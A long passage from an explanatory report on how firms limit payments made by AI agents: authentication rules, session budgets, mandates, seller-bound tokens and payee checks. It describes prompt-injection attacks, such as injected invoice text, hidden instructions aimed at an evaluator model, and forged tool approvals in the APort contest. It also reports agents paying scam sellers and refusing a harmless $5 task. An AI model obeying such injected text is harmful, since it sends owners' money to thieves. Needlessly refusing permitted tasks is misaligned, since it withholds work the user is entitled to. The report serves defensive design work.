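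The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but Article 5 doesn't mention how the total is divided among them. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a batch of €1,200 for hosting and €400 for cleaning. If the software swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so on the wording of the article her code would still be valid. A model can easily make that mistake by mixing up two labels. Das would catch the swap by treating each line of a batch as a separate payment with its own fingerprint, and a bank is free to do the same.

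The rules also assume that the person and the software are separate. Article 9 requires that a breach of one element not weaken the others, and it calls for safeguards when the payer uses a device for several purposes. An agent that knows the password and can read the codes sent to the same computer has both elements in practice. The bank would then receive a valid authentication for a payment that no person had looked at. An owner who relies on bank authentication for approval should keep one element on a device the agent can't use.

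### Trusted payees

Article 13 of the same regulation lets a payer approve a destination once instead of approving each payment to it. The payer must authenticate to create or change a list of trusted beneficiaries. The bank may then accept payments to anyone on the list without a further code, but it must still monitor them for signs of fraud. This is much like a payee list controlled by a person and, like a bare payee list, it sets no cap on amounts.

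The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's bank decides whether to apply the exemption. An owner therefore can't build an unattended agent that relies on the bank never asking for a code.

The EBA also answered a bank that wanted to let payers add a new payee to the list immediately before paying. The EBA allowed this, provided that the payer authenticates when adding the payee. The bank had pointed out in its question that Article 13, unlike Article 5, doesn't tie this authentication to the particular payee, but the EBA didn't address this point. An attacker who can substitute one new payee for another at that moment gains more than a single payment, so a list change needs at least as careful an approval as a transfer.

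Two further exemptions resemble policies that a firm might choose for its own agent. Article 14 requires authentication at the start of a series of equal payments to the same payee and lets the bank skip it for the rest. Article 16 lets the bank skip it for remote payments of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. These cumulative limits guard against splitting a large theft into small payments. For business customers, Article 17 lets banks replace the whole procedure with dedicated corporate systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are as secure, so the consumer rules may never apply to a firm's agent.

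### What the new regulation would change

The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament still has to approve the regulation. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the vote is provisionally set for 14 December, and most provisions are expected to apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

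The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April keeps dynamic linking. When a payer places an order remotely, the authentication must still link the payment to a specific amount and payee.

The future of the exemption for trusted beneficiaries is less certain. The articles on authentication don't mention a list of trusted payees. They leave all exemptions of this kind to new standards from the EBA, which must base them on the risk of fraud, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, or whether the payer is a consumer. Payments to trusted payees could qualify as low-risk, but the EBA would have to include the exemption in its standards, and its draft isn't due until a year after the regulation enters into force.

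The April text does add an exemption that would suit a hosting bill. The payer authenticates once, when setting up the arrangement, and the payer's bank may then make recurring transfers at the payee's request if the payer and payee have agreed on how often and how much. The amounts can vary if the agreement sets out the circumstances in which they may change. Article 14 of the 2018 rules covers only equal amounts, so it doesn't cover a bill that changes from month to month.

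An approver has to check the account number as well as the payee's name. Under the Council of the EU text, a payment counts as correctly executed if the bank follows the account number in the order, even if the customer supplied the wrong number. If a bookkeeper approves a payment with the hosting company's name but a thief's account number, the bank may have met its obligations. A check that compares the name with the account helps, and The Paypers reports that banks in the euro area have had to offer one for euro transfers since October 2025.

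### Approval for agents that work for hours

Approving every payment becomes impractical as agents do more. If an agent makes 200 small purchases a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each, the reviews take three hours and twenty minutes. People who get constant requests also tend to start approving them without reading them. The usual solution is to decide how much approval a payment needs based on its risk and how easily it can be reversed.

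The amount alone is a poor guide to which payments need approval, since a firm can usually recover a $1,200 overpayment to its hosting company more easily than $300 in cryptocurrency sent to a stranger. A firm could reasonably let the script pay the regular hosting bill within its cap and require approval for the first bank transfer to a plumber. It would also require approval for any blockchain payment to a new address, whatever the amount.

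Das proposes a way to approve a group of payments in advance while still checking each one. The owner sets an envelope, for example payments of up to €500 to a named set of payees, for invoices only, over one payment network and until a stated time. Software handles the payments inside the envelope, and each one still gets a fingerprint and a single-use permission. A request for €5,000, or for any payment to a payee outside the set, goes to a person.

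An owner might let more payments go through without approval as the agent builds a good record. But an agent that handles ordinary invoices well could still make a mistake on one sent by an attacker. Repeat payments to known suppliers are therefore the first candidates for less supervision. New payees and irreversible transfers should probably still require approval, however long the agent has gone without a mistake.

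The payment script should decide which payments need a person's approval, based on the payee, the amount and the payment network. If the model decided, an attacker could write "routine payment, no review needed" on an invoice, and the bookkeeper might never see the request.

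## The case for letting the agent choose payees within limits

A fixed payee list and human approval both hinder an agent whose job is to find sellers. Suppose the small firm wants to leave its hosting company and asks an agent to compare twenty rivals. Some websites sell reports on how often each company's servers have failed, for a few cents each. The firm can't list those websites beforehand, because finding them is part of the agent's task. The bookkeeper could approve each purchase, but her time would cost more than the reports.

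Supporters of spending limits would let the agent pay any seller it picks, up to a total limit. Many firms handle petty cash the same way. An employee with $50 for office supplies can go to any shop, and the firm accepts that the employee may overpay.

### Payees that nobody can list beforehand

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sells a service for agents that make many small purchases. Its developer guide, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, describes research agents that buy data as they need it, browser agents that pay to read restricted websites, and agents that choose a different AI model for each task and pay only for what they use. These purchases often cost less than $1, and sometimes a fraction of a cent. The minimum fee on a card payment can exceed the price, so the service pays in stablecoins. The service also saves developers from opening a billing account with every provider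 their agent might need.

AWS's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* mentions teams whose agents make thousands of calls an hour, too many for a person to approve one by one. The article is about t54, a company that sells security for agent payments.

Shoppers may let the agent choose the payee because they care about the item and the price but not the shop. Google announced a protocol for such purchases, AP2, in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they become available. A shopper who limited the agent to one shoe shop could miss a lower price at another, and the tickets could sell out while the agent waited for approval.

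### A three-cent purchase over x402

The data purchases use x402, a protocol that Coinbase started and that is named after the standard web server response code 402, "Payment Required". Mao and colleagues explain that the server sends payment instructions with the code, and the agent pays and repeats its request. The buyer needs no account with the seller. The purchase of one outage report could go as follows.

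1. The owner opens a payment session with a $5 budget that expires in an hour.
2. The agent searches a catalogue of paid services and finds a site that sells outage records.
3. The agent requests a report. The site's server answers with code 402, a price of $0.03 in a stablecoin and the blockchain address to pay.
4. The payment service confirms that three cents fits in the remaining budget and has the wallet provider sign the payment.
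5. The agent repeats the request with proof of payment attached, and the server sends the report. The session has $4.97 left.

A payment script with a fixed list would reject this purchase at the fourth step, because its table has no row for the seller. The owner could add a row after finding out who runs the site and confirming the address, but five minutes of that work would cost far more than three cents, and the agent might need a different site by then.

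The $5 budget would let the agent buy 166 such reports, but it would also let the agent buy the same report 166 times or pay $5 for a blank page. Text injected into a search result could send the agent to a thief's site that charges whatever is left in the session's budget. In each case, the firm loses at most $5 from that session.

The price is not always known in advance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes an x402 option called "upto", in which the agent sets a ceiling and the seller charges at the end for what the agent used. This suits AI models priced by the length of their answers. But the seller measures the usage, so an owner working out the worst case should assume the seller will charge the full ceiling.

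### A budget the model can't raise

AWS released AgentCore payments as a preview in May 2026 and in full that August. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that each session can have a spending limit and an expiry time. The service checks every payment against the remaining budget before signing it, and returns the amount to the budget if the signing fails. This check runs outside the model, so an injected instruction can't raise the limit.

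The user funds a wallet at Coinbase or at Privy, a wallet company owned by Stripe, and separately gives the agent permission to spend the money. The user can withdraw the money or the permission at any time. The developer sets the budget. AWS supplies separate access roles so that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it, but a developer who gives the agent's program both roles loses that protection.

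The sample code in AWS's *Create a payment session* sets a budget of $100 and an expiry time of 60 minutes, but it has no field for a payee. The budget is optional, and without one the session has only a time limit, so the agent can spend whatever the wallet and the user's permission allow.

The cap also applies to each session separately, and AWS offers a setting that opens sessions automatically with a default limit. In the worst case, repeated sessions can empty the wallet, just as repeated payments can with the payment script. If the wallet holds $50 and each session has a $5 budget, ten bad sessions can spend it all. An owner who wants to risk no more than $20 should put only $20 in the wallet, however small the session budget is.

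In addition to the session's spending limit, AWS recommends a control on which sellers the agent can choose. The developer can route the agent's calls through a gateway with a policy that restricts which paid tools the agent may use. This partly replaces a payee list, but the policy approves services rather than payment addresses. Under x402 the seller's server supplies the address for each payment, so someone who took over an approved server could substitute their own.

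### When the destination becomes fixed

These designs differ in when someone decides where the money goes. With a payment script, the owner decides while building the system or editing the payee table. To steal money, an attacker has to change the table or get onto it by posing as a supplier.

When a person approves a payment, she also fixes where the money goes, so an attacker has to deceive her or switch the account after she has looked at it. If the only control is a session budget, the destination isn't fixed until the model pays, and an attacker only has to influence what the model reads.

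Leaving the choice of payee until later lets the agent use a seller that opened yesterday or a price that dropped an hour ago, but it also allows more text from strangers to affect the result. AP2 lets the user consent some time before the agent pays, either fixing the destination or leaving it open within stated conditions.

### A mandate signed before the agent shops

An AP2 mandate is a permission that software can read and check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. A user who is present signs both for a finished order, which amounts to human approval of that payment. A user who will be away signs "open" versions that set conditions, and the agent fills in the details later.

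1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as the model, the size and a limit of $100.
2. A screen run by software with no language model in it shows the conditions to the user, who signs them. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $95. The shop signs the details of the order, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key.
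4. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment with the user's conditions. If it fits, that company releases a credential for the payment.
5. The shop compares the order with the conditions on the goods and completes the sale.

The conditions can be broad or narrow. According to a guide by the company Eco, they can include allowed merchants, allowed payees, a budget, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases. If the user names three shops, an injected instruction can't make the agent pay a fourth. If the user names none, the agent chooses one when it pays, as it would with a session budget.

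AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for the checks in the last two steps, but these checks don't protect the user equally well. A dishonest shop can skip the check on its own order. The company holding the card details checks the payment, but it receives only a fingerprint of the order. It could refuse a charge of $150 or a payee outside the user's list, but it might not notice that the $95 was for the wrong shoes.

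Reuse is another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, because otherwise it could buy several pairs with one permission. But AP2 also treats the agent as a possible attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule, so somebody else, most plausibly the company holding the card details, has to track how many times the mandate is used.

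The signatures should help after a bad purchase, because the two mandates and their receipts record what the user allowed and what the shop sold. A user who asked for shoes under $100 can prove it, but the protocol leaves the handling of disputes to others. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, is continuing work on the standard.

### Tokens for one seller

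Stripe, a payments company, lets an agent pay a seller without revealing the customer's card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which stands for a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. The agent's software creates a token for one seller and sets the currency, the maximum amount and, optionally, an expiry time. The seller uses the token to charge the customer, and the agent can cancel the token at any time before the charge.

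If a token is limited to $95 at the shoe shop, the shop can't charge $950, and a thief who copies the token can't spend it elsewhere. These limits protect the customer from the seller and from anyone who intercepts the payment, but not from a bad choice by the agent, because the agent's software names the seller just before paying. If an injected line has led the model to buy from a fake shop with a Stripe account, the software will create a valid token for that shop.

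Some other agent credentials don't restrict the agent to one seller. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe executive on tokens from Mastercard and Visa that an agent can use with any seller that accepts agent payments. These tokens reflect the customer's instructions in some way, but an owner comparing products should still check whether a token limits which sellers the agent can pay.

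Stripe has also combined seller-bound tokens with human approval in the agent version of Link, its consumer wallet. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the agent describes the purchase and the customer approves it before Link issues a token or a single-use card, which can be limited to one merchant. At launch, every request needed approval, although Stripe planned to let customers set spending limits instead. If a person sees the seller's name before the agent pays, the token can fix the seller when that person consents. Otherwise, the same token fixes the seller only when the agent pays.

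The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo, suits an agent that buys repeatedly from the same seller. Mao and colleagues describe sessions in which the buyer places money in escrow and then signs vouchers for small amounts as it uses the service. For the outage reports, the agent could put $1 in escrow for one site and sign a three-cent voucher per report. If the site proved useless, it could collect no more than $1.

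### Permissions in a smart account

On a blockchain, the owner can write limits into a smart account, a wallet that runs as a program and can apply different rules to different keys. The owner might keep a key with full control and give the agent another that can spend $5 a day until Friday. Someone who stole the agent's key could then take at most $5 a day, and the owner could cancel the key without moving the rest of the money.

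*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes five patterns for connecting agents to blockchains. An agent may simply read data, or it may simulate transactions and propose one, roughly as a model does when it sends proposals to a payment script. In delegated execution, it acts under permissions someone else has set, as with the $5 key. It may also sign transactions autonomously, as Lobstar Wilde did, or work with several other agents.

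The owner sets the smart account's rules when granting the permission, and the network enforces them at each payment. If the rules include a list of recipients, the account can pay only those recipients. Without a list, the agent can choose any payee within the daily limit.

### Compensation after a loss

Some researchers accept that agents will make bad payments and focus on who bears the cost. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs. The researchers argue that better models make failures rarer but can't guarantee that users won't lose money. Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research says the result of the proposal is that "user protection is deterministic, not probabilistic".

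Under the proposal, when an agent does a task such as writing a report, an escrow account holds its fee until somebody has verified the delivery. The customer risks little beyond the fee. For a task such as exchanging currency, the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, so the agent's provider has to post collateral. An underwriter can also promise, in return for a premium, to repay the customer if the agent fails.

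This arrangement sets out who will cover a loss, and under what conditions, before the work starts, without limiting whom the agent can pay. A customer who wants $10,000 changed into Canadian dollars could let the agent choose the dealer and still get the money back after a failure. But that protection depends on the underwriter's funds and on how failure is defined. The researchers expect pricing these risks to be the main obstacle. An underwriter who can't price a risk may refuse to cover it or charge too much.

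Delivery is also hard to verify when the work requires judgement. Mao and colleagues describe an escrow system at Virtuals Protocol in which a separate "evaluator" agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. If the evaluator is a language model, a dishonest seller could hide an instruction in the delivered report telling it to approve the work. The evaluator would then release the money to the seller.

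### A $5 card for eleven agents

In a small experiment reported in *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agent setups a prepaid card with $5 on it and told them to spend it on anything they liked online. Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to donate to charity. A person had to complete the form for one donation and confirmed the final click for another. Only the third, $5 to Médecins Sans Frontières, appears to have gone through without help.

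The paper is a half-joke for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, and it reports one attempt per setup. Nobody tried to trick the agents, so their good choices don't show that they would resist a thief. The experiment does show how a low cap limits losses when an agent is free to choose whom to pay. The researchers gave the agents the card's full number and security code and printed both in their paper, knowing they could lose no more than $5.

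### Small payments to the wrong payee

Critics object that a budget doesn't control who receives the money or limit the harm a payment can cause. An agent with a $5 budget can still pay a thief. Even a three-cent payment to a person under sanctions may break the law. A seller could send false data that leads the firm to choose a bad hosting company and lose far more than $5. A purchased report might also contain an injected instruction that makes the agent misuse its other tools.

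Supporters can reply that the direct loss is small enough to treat as a running cost. Suppose a firm opens 200 sessions a year with a $5 budget each, and thieves take the whole budget in 1% of them. The firm loses $10 a year. If the agent's research saves it $300 on hosting, a payee list that prevented the theft but also blocked the research would leave the firm worse off. AWS advises developers to start with a small budget and raise it as the agent proves reliable, and the Agent Money Benchmark similarly recommends granting authority based on measured performance.

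For larger purchases, seller-bound tokens and refunds provide some of the protection. A token prevents an overcharge, and Stripe handles refunds on it as it does for ordinary card payments. That makes a mistaken $95 shoe order tolerable for many customers, especially if a signed mandate shows what they asked for. Refunds help much less with x402 purchases in stablecoins, because the buyer depends on the seller to return the money and hardly anyone would pursue a seller for three cents.

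That reluctance also gives thieves a reason to steal small amounts from many people. A fake data site that took $5 from each of 10,000 agents would collect $50,000, and no single owner would have much reason to investigate. A company that sees payments from many agents could more easily notice the pattern. AWS has replaced the original catalogue of more than 10,000 paid services with a shorter, curated one, but it chooses services by popularity, description and availability, which a patient fraudster could probably fake. The security company t54 goes further by scoring services in real time, in addition to the session limits.

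## What a destination check stops and what it lets through

A payee list would have blocked the $5 payment to the fake data site, since nobody would have listed the site. But a list only helps if the check that enforces it withstands attacks. In March 2026, APort Technologies opened a public contest in which players tried to talk AI bank tellers into making forbidden transfers. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed the players' attacks on 14 models, with and without a program that checked each transfer against the rules.

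Uchibeke founded APort, which develops the check, and also designed, ran and analyzed the study. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. Uchibeke has released the replays and the scoring code, so others can recompute most of the results.

### 4,371 attacks, with and without the check

The contest offered $6,500 in prizes and had five levels, each with its own payment rules.

| Level | Permitted payees | Largest payment |
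|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 |
| 2 | Three listed payees | $2,500 |
| 3 | One listed payee | $500 |
| 4 | One listed payee, with an audit code | $1,000 |
| 5 | Nobody | None |

Players produced 4,371 usable attacks in 1,128 sessions, nearly all within one week. Uchibeke sent the attacks to each model in two forms, one with only the attacker's last message and one with all the attacker's messages in order. The models came from eight companies and included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

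In one condition, a simulated bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested. In the other, a deterministic program blocked any transfer that broke the level's rules. Because the model named the recipient, the program had to check that name against a list, which is easier to get wrong than a script that looks up a label.

Uchibeke's software scored the replays by reading the log of executed transfers. Two other models also judged the transcripts, and one missed more than a third of the forbidden transfers in the log.

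Only levels 2 to 4 test a payee list. Their results were as follows.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Replays with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Replays with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Replays with a payment to an unlisted payee | 140 | 0 |

There are fewer replays with the check because three models didn't complete all the longer conversations in that condition. Uchibeke therefore also compared the 68,970 cases in which the same attack, in the same form, ran on the same model with and without the check. Of these, 105 ended in a payment to an unlisted payee without the check, and none did with it. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check prevented these payments by refusing transfers rather than by discouraging requests.

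Payments went through in 25,370 replays, so the program did not keep money from unlisted payees simply by refusing every request. It evaluated 25,640 transfer requests and refused 187: 148 because of the recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for a missing audit code.

Those 148 refusals are a better measure of how hard the players tested the payee rule than the 69,297 replays. In most replays the model either requested no payment or named a listed payee, so the rule had nothing to stop. According to the log, no forbidden transfer got through. Outsiders can check that from the released data, but they can't recount the 148 refusals because the data omit the reasons for refusals.

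*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) had earlier reported a larger contrast from the live contest. Players succeeded in 74.6 percent of their attempts at level 1 and in none of their 879 attempts at level 5. But neither level had a payee list. Level 1 permitted any recipient, so players who won there had usually broken no payment rule, and level 5 permitted no payments at all. Uchibeke's blog post *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* calls level 5 "unwinnable by design". The level 5 result confirms that the program enforced a total ban, which is much simpler than telling permitted payees from forbidden ones.

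Some players felt cheated by this. In the comments on CTFtime (2026), a site that lists security contests, one player describes trying other message formats, sending several actions in one request and directly manipulating the connection to the server, but the server still refused every payment. Such technical attacks are rare in the replays, which consist mainly of attempts to persuade the model.

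### The upper bound of 0.38 percent

The failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. Uchibeke calculates how high it could be before such a result would be surprising.

Let *p* be the chance that a session gets at least one forbidden payment past the check. The chance that none of *n* independent sessions succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The replays at levels 2 to 4 came from 790 sessions, and if *p* were 0.38 percent, the chance of 790 failures in a row would be about 5 percent. A higher *p* would make the observed result less likely still. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

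3 / 790 ≈ 0.38 percent.

The bound is based on sessions rather than replays because the replays aren't independent. If the check stops one player's trick on the first model, it will almost certainly stop the same trick on the thirteenth, so repeating the attack adds little information. Using all 69,297 replays as the number of trials would treat one trick as dozens of separate tests and give a bound of 0.0043 percent, almost 90 times lower than the session-based bound.

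A program that compares two addresses correctly will reject the wrong one every time, however many people try, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the check fails. The remaining risk lies in bugs that none of the players triggered. The bound also covers only attacks like those in the contest, which excludes cases where a thief's account is on the payee list or the agent has another way to pay.

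### Half the failures came from two sessions

Without the check, the 140 payments to unlisted payees came from 24 of the 790 sessions. One session accounted for 67 of them, the top two for half, and the top ten for 90 percent.

Most of these failures came from forged approvals. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, all at level 2, players included fake output from the bank's tool for verifying recipients, showing the payee as already approved. These attempts led to 111 forbidden payments when the models received the whole conversation, but only one when they received just the last message. Other attacks caused only 28 of the 140 failures, so the session with 67 must have used the forged approval.

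Players repeated whatever worked, and Uchibeke then replayed each attempt on up to 14 models, which multiplied the effect of the forged approval. It fooled seven of the models. With the check in place, it never led to a forbidden payment, because the program compared the recipient with the list without reading the conversation.

The failure rate without the check, 140 in 76,842 or about 0.18 percent, is a poor guide to what an owner should expect. It would have been about a fifth as high if nobody in the contest had thought of forging an approval, and it could have been many times higher if the trick had spread among the players.

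Uchibeke argues against going without a list, even with one of the five models that paid no unlisted payee without the check. No attack at these levels worked on more than five of the 14 models, so switching models would probably defeat a known attack but might expose the agent to a different one. The replays also understate what a determined thief could do, because the players wrote their messages for the contest's own tellers and a replayed message can't change after a refusal. A thief can keep rewording an invoice until the firm's model accepts it.

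### 809 prompts that led every model to pay

Level 4 produced far more payments than the other levels with a payee list. Without the check, the models requested a transfer in 79.4 percent of level 4 replays, compared with 3 percent at level 2 and 0.1 percent at level 3. When Uchibeke sent the last message of each of the 1,293 attacks to all 14 models, 809 of those messages led every model to request a payment. Each time, the bank paid the listed payee.

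These 809 prompts may not have defeated the 14 models, which could have been following their instructions when they paid the listed payee. Level 4 told the agent to process transfers that had a valid audit code, an approved recipient and an amount within the limit. The transaction history contained earlier transfers to that payee with valid codes, and the verification tool confirmed the address. The contest counted such payments as wins because Uchibeke had designed the level to have a legitimate solution.

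During the contest, one player complained on CTFtime that the history had been empty for the first few days and that the level became solvable only after the organizers filled it in. Uchibeke replied that the organizers had added hints but made no other significant changes.

Uchibeke doesn't call the 809 payments legitimate either, and writes that a permitted payment is "not an acquittal". The people who wrote the prompts were trying to extract money, and a match with the payee list doesn't show that they were entitled to it or that the purpose they gave was real. A payment script would also pay the hosting company for a server that nobody had ordered, if the amount was under the cap. Uchibeke did not assess which payments were justified. He had planned to have people label about 300 replays to check the two judge models, but did not complete that work.

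Level 4 accounts for 24,814 of the 25,370 replays in which money moved despite the check. The study therefore contains thousands of payments to approved payees but hardly any evidence about how many the owner would have wanted. It also can't show how often a payee list blocks a payment the owner wants, because every request began with an attack. Measuring that would require ordinary tasks, such as the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools.

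### Approved sellers that charge too much

A payment to the right payee can still be a mistake. Lobstar Wilde, for example, sent its 52 million tokens to the person it meant to tip. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) studied mistakes of this kind by giving agents small budgets and letting them buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest.

The researchers work for BlockRun, which publishes the benchmark and operates the gateway that all 12 models ran through. The company therefore has a commercial interest in people using AI models to make purchases. The sellers and their data were simulated, but the payments were real transfers of a dollar stablecoin over x402, usually for fractions of a cent.

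Each model attempted 80 payment tasks once, for a total of 960 runs. In a typical task, a client asked for a calculation, such as the combined value of several companies, and the agent had to buy the prices and share counts it needed. It then submitted an answer and an expense report. Software compared the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the expense report. A run failed if the answer was wrong or if the agent paid twice for the same data, even when its answer was correct.

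Chen and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the agents' 175 failed runs. The table adds the check that could have stopped the payment.

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Check that could have stopped the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 55 | Duplicate key |
| Price above the listed price | 55 | Price match |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 | Expiry check or list of sellers |
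| Wrong, untraceable or undelivered data | 12 | None |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 | None |
| Wrong final answer | 25 | None |
| Unfinished task | 8 | None |

A check on the destination address would have caught none of these failures, because all the simulated sellers, honest and dishonest, received payments in one shared wallet. Real sellers can share an address too, as customers of some cryptocurrency exchanges do.

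With separate wallets, a payee list could have stopped payments to unapproved sellers, but these account for at most ten of the 175 failures. The list would have prevented the duplicate payments and inflated prices only if the owner had known beforehand which sellers would cheat.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often sellers' traps worked. An agent could meet several traps in one run, so these counts differ from the number of failed runs. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agents paid in 60 of 343 cases. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108. These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 successful scams.

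Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment error, while GPT-6 Luna passed 36. A payment task cost about $0.07 with Luna and $1.43 with Fable 5.2, but good payment checks would not have made Luna as reliable. Only 26 of its 44 failures involved a payment or budget error. Even a perfect payment script would not have prevented the other 18, and the script's refusals might have left some of the 26 tasks unfinished.

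### Duplicate keys

A duplicate key identifies what the owner is paying for. The script stores the key of each payment and refuses a second payment with the same key. The hard part is deciding what to include in the key.

Payment software often attaches a random key to each request, so that a retry after a lost connection doesn't cause a second payment. These keys wouldn't have stopped the repeat charges in the benchmark, because the agent made a new request when the seller sent a new demand, and that request would have had a new key.

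A rule against repeating the same payee and amount, like the one in the hosting-bill script, would have had the opposite problem of blocking some legitimate purchases. In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, two agents each made 12 purchases from four sellers, all for $0.001, so each agent must have bought at least three items from one seller. If the script had identified payees by wallet address, it would have blocked 11 of each agent's 12 purchases, because each agent's payments all went to one address.

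The key therefore has to identify the item, for example by combining the seller's name with the item's catalogue number. The script should take that number from the catalogue or from the web address the agent requested. If it relied on the seller's description, a dishonest seller could call the same spreadsheet "version 2" and charge for it again. With a reliable item number, the key could have stopped the duplicate payment in all 55 runs.

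Stopping a duplicate payment doesn't complete the task, though. After the 12 purchases, a seller asked both agents to pay again for a sheet of company filings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another $0.001 and failed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet from a different seller for $0.010 and passed. A duplicate key would have blocked Sonnet's second payment, but Sonnet would still have had to find another seller. Sonnet paid again in all nine cases where a seller demanded it, so a script that refuses such payments should give the reason in a form the model can use.

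Refused agents also tend to try again. At level 5 of the APort contest, where the rules permitted no payments, the models made 9,385 transfer requests in 4,960 replays, and the check refused them all. Repeated attempts may mean the model is confused or someone is attacking it, so a payment script can stop accepting proposals after a few refusals and notify a person.

For the hosting bill, the natural key is the supplier and the month, such as `hosting / 2026-06`. An invoice number is less reliable because whoever writes the invoice can invent a new one. The proposal would need a field for the month, and the script should accept only the current month or the previous one. An attacker could then make the firm pay a bill early, but could not make it pay for June twice.

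### Price matches and caps

A price match compares the amount in the proposal with a price from a source that the seller can't change at the moment of payment. Each item in the benchmark had a listed price, and a script that refused any quote above it could have stopped the overpayment in all 55 runs where the main failure was an inflated price. A seller that controls the list could still get past this check by raising the listed price first, so the script should save a copy of the list before the agent starts shopping.

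The hosting company's contract price is $1,200 a month, but the payee table allows payments of up to $1,500. The difference leaves room for small extras, but it also lets an incorrect bill of $1,450 through. With a limit of two payments in 30 days, the firm could pay $3,000 for a service that costs $1,200. If the script accepts only the contract price and one payment for each month, it can pay at most $1,200 for June.

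Because the check is this precise, the script will refuse a legitimate price increase until somebody updates the table. Many bills also have no fixed price. For electricity or cloud storage, the script can multiply the contract's unit price by the quantity on the bill, but it then depends on the supplier's measurement. A range based on earlier bills is easier to set up and catches a bill ten times the usual size, but it misses one that is 10 percent too high.

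A spending cap would have caught few of the benchmark's failures. Every task already had a budget, and Chen and colleagues didn't name overspending as the main cause of any failed run. In the example with the filings, Sonnet failed after spending $0.013 of a $0.024 budget, while Opus passed after spending $0.022. A limit on the price of each item could have stopped only the inflated quotes that exceeded it.

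Caps are more useful against losses that no other check anticipates. A seller might deliver useless data at the listed price under a new catalogue number, and neither a duplicate-key check nor a price match would block the payment. A limit on total spending would at least stop the purchases eventually, but the check has to keep a record of earlier payments to enforce it. *Before the Tool Call* acknowledges that the first version of APort's specification judged each request separately, so it couldn't catch a large transfer split into small ones. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

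Checks before payment could have stopped the main error in up to 120 of the 175 failed runs. Another ten failed because of an incorrect expense report, which the script could have produced from its own log instead of leaving it to the model. The other 45 involved bad data, wrong answers or unfinished work, which a payment script cannot correct.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

All these checks are code, and code without a language model can still lose a lot of money. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of mistaken orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

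Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market. An old function counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using this function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

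In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned the old function back on. The function kept sending smaller orders for each customer order, even after the customer order had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

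Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the part that was sending new orders. A payment script can fail in the same way if its log shows that the firm has paid the June bill but the duplicate check reads a copy from before the payment. The script would then keep making the same payment, always to the right account and for the right amount.

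Knight had other controls, but they didn't stop the orders. One limited the price of each order but not the number of orders, and it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could halt trading. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

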